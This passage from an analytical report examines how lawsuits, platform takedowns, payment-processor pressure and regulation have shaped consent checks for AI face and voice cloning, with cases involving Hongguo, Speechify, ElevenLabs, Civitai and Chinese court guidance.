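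Public anger also played a part. In late March several bloggers and models accused the makers of *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, an AI-generated serial with more than 40 million views on Hongguo, of copying their faces, clothes and makeup. TechNode's *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims* (2026) reports that Hongguo removed the serial after a 72-hour review because the producer could not show that it had used the material lawfully, and barred the producer from uploading for 15 days. Within days, according to Cao's *Outcry over AI images in drama series* (2026), a committee representing actors condemned unauthorised face swaps and voice clones, and the studio of the actor Yi Yangqianxi hired lawyers over dramas that used his likeness. The OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Infringe on Celebrity Likeness, Prompt Legal Action* (2026) reports that some platforms removed those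 dramas after public complaints and "governance requirements".

Hongguo also had a business reason to favour human actors. Shen's *After a flood of AI-generated dramas* describes viewers and platforms losing patience with awkward AI performers and chaotic plots. Hongguo set aside more than 1.5 billion yuan in guaranteed support for live-action productions in 2026 and raised the average guarantee per title by about 60 per cent.

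The ruling may have influenced how Hongguo judged the serial. In both cases the producer lost because it could not show how it had made the faces, and a platform that might be liable for a drama has a clear reason to demand such proof. But the 15-day suspension was a mild penalty. AI has cut the cost of an episode from 50,000 yuan to 5,000 and production time from weeks to days, so a producer can prepare its next upload while suspended.

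The practice continued elsewhere after the ruling and the clean-up. In late April, the broadcaster Zhejiang TV showed an AI-generated drama whose characters, according to widespread complaints, resembled the actors Xiao Zhan and Wang Yibo. OECD's *AI-Generated Faces in Chinese Short Drama Spark Portrait Rights Infringement Controversy* reports that the actors' studios were pursuing legal action. Hongguo's measures apply to what it streams, not to the generators that produce the faces.

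### What tests of consent checks found

Voice-cloning services offer better evidence of whether the generators themselves have changed, because outsiders have tested them more than once. In March 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports assessed six: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. According to Biometric Update, these were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked customers to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed.

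Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that researchers easily cloned voices from publicly accessible audio on four of the six services they tested. Four of the six also let customers create a clone for free. A fraudster therefore needed neither the speaker's permission nor much money.

An earlier test by the news organisation Proof News helps to explain why the checks were so weak. Its reporters tested the $5 version of Eleven Labs' service, and the company told them that customers of the professional version, which cost $99 a month, had to pass a voice verification. Eleven Labs therefore had a check that it did not apply to its cheapest paying customers. That is strong evidence for a claimant who has to prove that a careful company could have done more. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* describes the few technical hurdles at other services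 as fairly easy to get round.

The newest test concerns only Speechify. On 27 July 2026 Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general to investigate the company. Students from a UCLA law clinic prepared the complaint. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that the testers cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed their voice. They also made a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocalls. Speechify's consent declaration and script-reading step did not prevent this.

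Speechify was among the four weak services in 2025 and failed again sixteen months later. In between, Judge Oetken allowed the voice actors' case against Lovo to proceed, and Eleven Labs settled with the two narrators. Neither event seems to have persuaded Speechify to verify consent effectively. The two tests are not fully comparable, because different people ran them and the second group was building a case against the company. No regulator has ruled on the complaint. A judge might also see some progress in the script-reading step, though it does not stop strangers from cloning people's voices.

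Oetken's case concerned voices that Lovo had cloned itself, while Speechify's customers upload the voices they want to clone. A lawyer could reasonably have told Speechify that the ruling did not cover its business. This may be the main reason the early voice cases have had so little effect on consent checks.

### Why open-weight models are harder to control

If a judge orders a hosted service to stop generating fake nude images of people or imitating a particular singer, the company can change the software once for all its customers. That is why nearly all the companies in these cases could respond within days when they wanted to.

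A court order to the developer of an open-weight model does not change the copies people have already downloaded, which they can share or train further to remove a safeguard. Little changes even if the developer shuts down. When Proof News tested an online cloning tool built by Coqui AI, whose voice models were public, the company appeared to be shutting down.

Pressure therefore moves to the sites where people find such files. The largest test so far is Civitai, a site for sharing image models that had 23.2 million visits a month by April 2024, according to LA Weekly. Its users shared add-on models of real people, similar to the Ultraman add-ons in the Hangzhou case, and some used them to make sexual images.

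On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, including harmless images and those of private individuals. In *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai told its users that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be complete that week. Its card processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content and was going to stop serving the site on 23 May. Civitai had already tried a milder measure by stopping users from earning money with content showing real people and making that content harder to find.

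Civitai also cited new legislation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The Take It Down Act became law that same month, but it would not have required Civitai to delete an innocent portrait or the model that made it. The payment companies' demand explains both the breadth of the ban and its speed. Another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, later restricted models of celebrities, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that it too was responding to payment processors. No judgment against either site preceded these changes.

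404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users, who had started organising an archive earlier in May, uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another site that hosts AI models. Still, a casual user could no longer find a model of a classmate or an actress on the most convenient site. That probably prevented some misuse, though nobody has measured how much.

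A ban on models of particular people also works only as long as users need a separate model for each victim. Speechify needs between 5 and 60 seconds of audio to clone a voice. If an open-weight model can do the same, its users don't need a model made for the victim, and a sharing site could protect her only by refusing to host the general model. The site would find that much harder to justify, because many people use such models lawfully.

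### Courts compared with payment firms, regulators and app stores

Civitai had less than a week to meet its payment partners' demands. The Amsterdam court took 35 days to rule against xAI, which is quick for a court, and the narrators' case against Eleven Labs lasted more than a year without a ruling. Payment firms can also reach companies that would ignore a foreign judgment, since a site that sells subscriptions needs a way to collect payment.

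But payment firms decide in private. Civitai's users could not make a case to the processor or appeal against its decision, and they lost harmless portraits along with sexual models. When a platform wrongly hid Tang's post about holiday jobs, by contrast, a judge could order it to restore the post. Payment firms also act on their own concerns. The processor that left Civitai objected to explicit material, so it would probably not have objected to the cloned voice in Mara Holt's supplement advertisement. A site that takes no money, or takes only cryptocurrency, can ignore card companies.

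Regulators can act quickly without a formal ruling, as the Japanese minister did with Seedance, but they have to decide which problem deserves attention. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, Consumer Reports asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. The Consumer Federation also requested an investigation in July 2026. Like San Francisco's city attorney, the FTC could act without tracing any one victim's clone.

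Apple and Google can remove an app from nearly every phone, but ClothOff survived losing its place in both stores. Apple and Google have the most influence over companies that want a respectable mass-market business.

Insurers could act earlier than any of them, by refusing to cover a company that has no consent checks. Film insurers already usually expect producers to obtain written permission from identifiable people before a film is released, and an insurer could similarly demand proof that a voice service verifies speakers. However, none of the company changes described here has been traced to an insurer. Insurers also depend on the courts, unlike payment firms. If judges rarely make providers pay, insurers expect few claims and have little reason to demand safeguards.

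### Small awards and the rules that follow them

The evidence so far fits the view that the awards are too small to change what companies build. Manfred Lehmann received €4,000 for two videos, Yin received 250,000 yuan, and Lovo's bankruptcy may leave its two voice actors with nothing. China Daily's editorial blames the continuing misuse of faces largely on the low cost of infringement. Zhao Zhanling, a Beijing lawyer, told Cao that collecting evidence, having it notarised and going to court can be too expensive for ordinary people. Companies have changed their products most when a film studio, union, government or payment firm objected, and few victims have that kind of support.

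Others see the early rulings as the foundation for larger claims and stricter laws. China is the best example. Yin won a modest sum, but the Supreme People's Court then held up the judgment as a model, and in its 2026 guidance it told courts nationwide to treat cloning a recognisable voice without permission as an infringement. A provider that had cloned the voices of 500 narrators without permission might once have expected a single lawsuit. If all 500 now sued and each received what Yin did, it would owe 125 million yuan.

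Precedents can also raise the chance of winning without raising the award. In the earlier calculation, the check became worth its cost to the voice service once the expected chance of a successful claim rose from 2 per cent to only 2.4 per cent. A narrator whose lawyer can point to Article 4 of the guidance is more likely to sue and to win.

The American rulings have been less useful to victims so far. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the Lovo decision, stresses the importance of state law for voice actors. The Consumer Federation uses state law too, citing Tennessee's voice statute and laws against digital forgery in Pennsylvania and Washington. It also argues that Speechify creates the cloned speech itself and so cannot rely on Section 230, much as the investors argued against Meta in *Bouck*. A state attorney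 general who accepted this argument could sue on behalf of the public.

Many of the new laws were not responses to court rulings. The European Parliament voted for its nudify ban on the day of the Amsterdam ruling, and the Parliament and the court were responding to the same scandal. Tennessee passed its law on simulated voices before Judge Oetken had issued any ruling in the Lovo case.

The difference between ByteDance's apps and Speechify is at least consistent with the view that rulings change what companies build. ByteDance's Chinese apps began to verify a live person before creating an avatar in February 2026, while Speechify, an American service, still accepted its customers' word five months later. By then, Chinese courts had held companies liable for cloning a voice without consent, and no American court had reached a final judgment of that kind against a voice-cloning company. Regulation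 could also explain the difference, since Chinese rules in force since January 2023 require providers of face and voice editing tools to prompt users to obtain the separate consent of the person shown or heard. Eleven Labs was also already verifying speakers on its professional plan before any of these rulings.

The Supreme People's Court's guidance is a clearer test of whether courts change what companies build, because it applies to every voice provider in China, including those that nobody has sued or criticised. If those providers start asking for proof of consent in 2027, without a new campaign by regulators, that will be good evidence that the courts caused the change.
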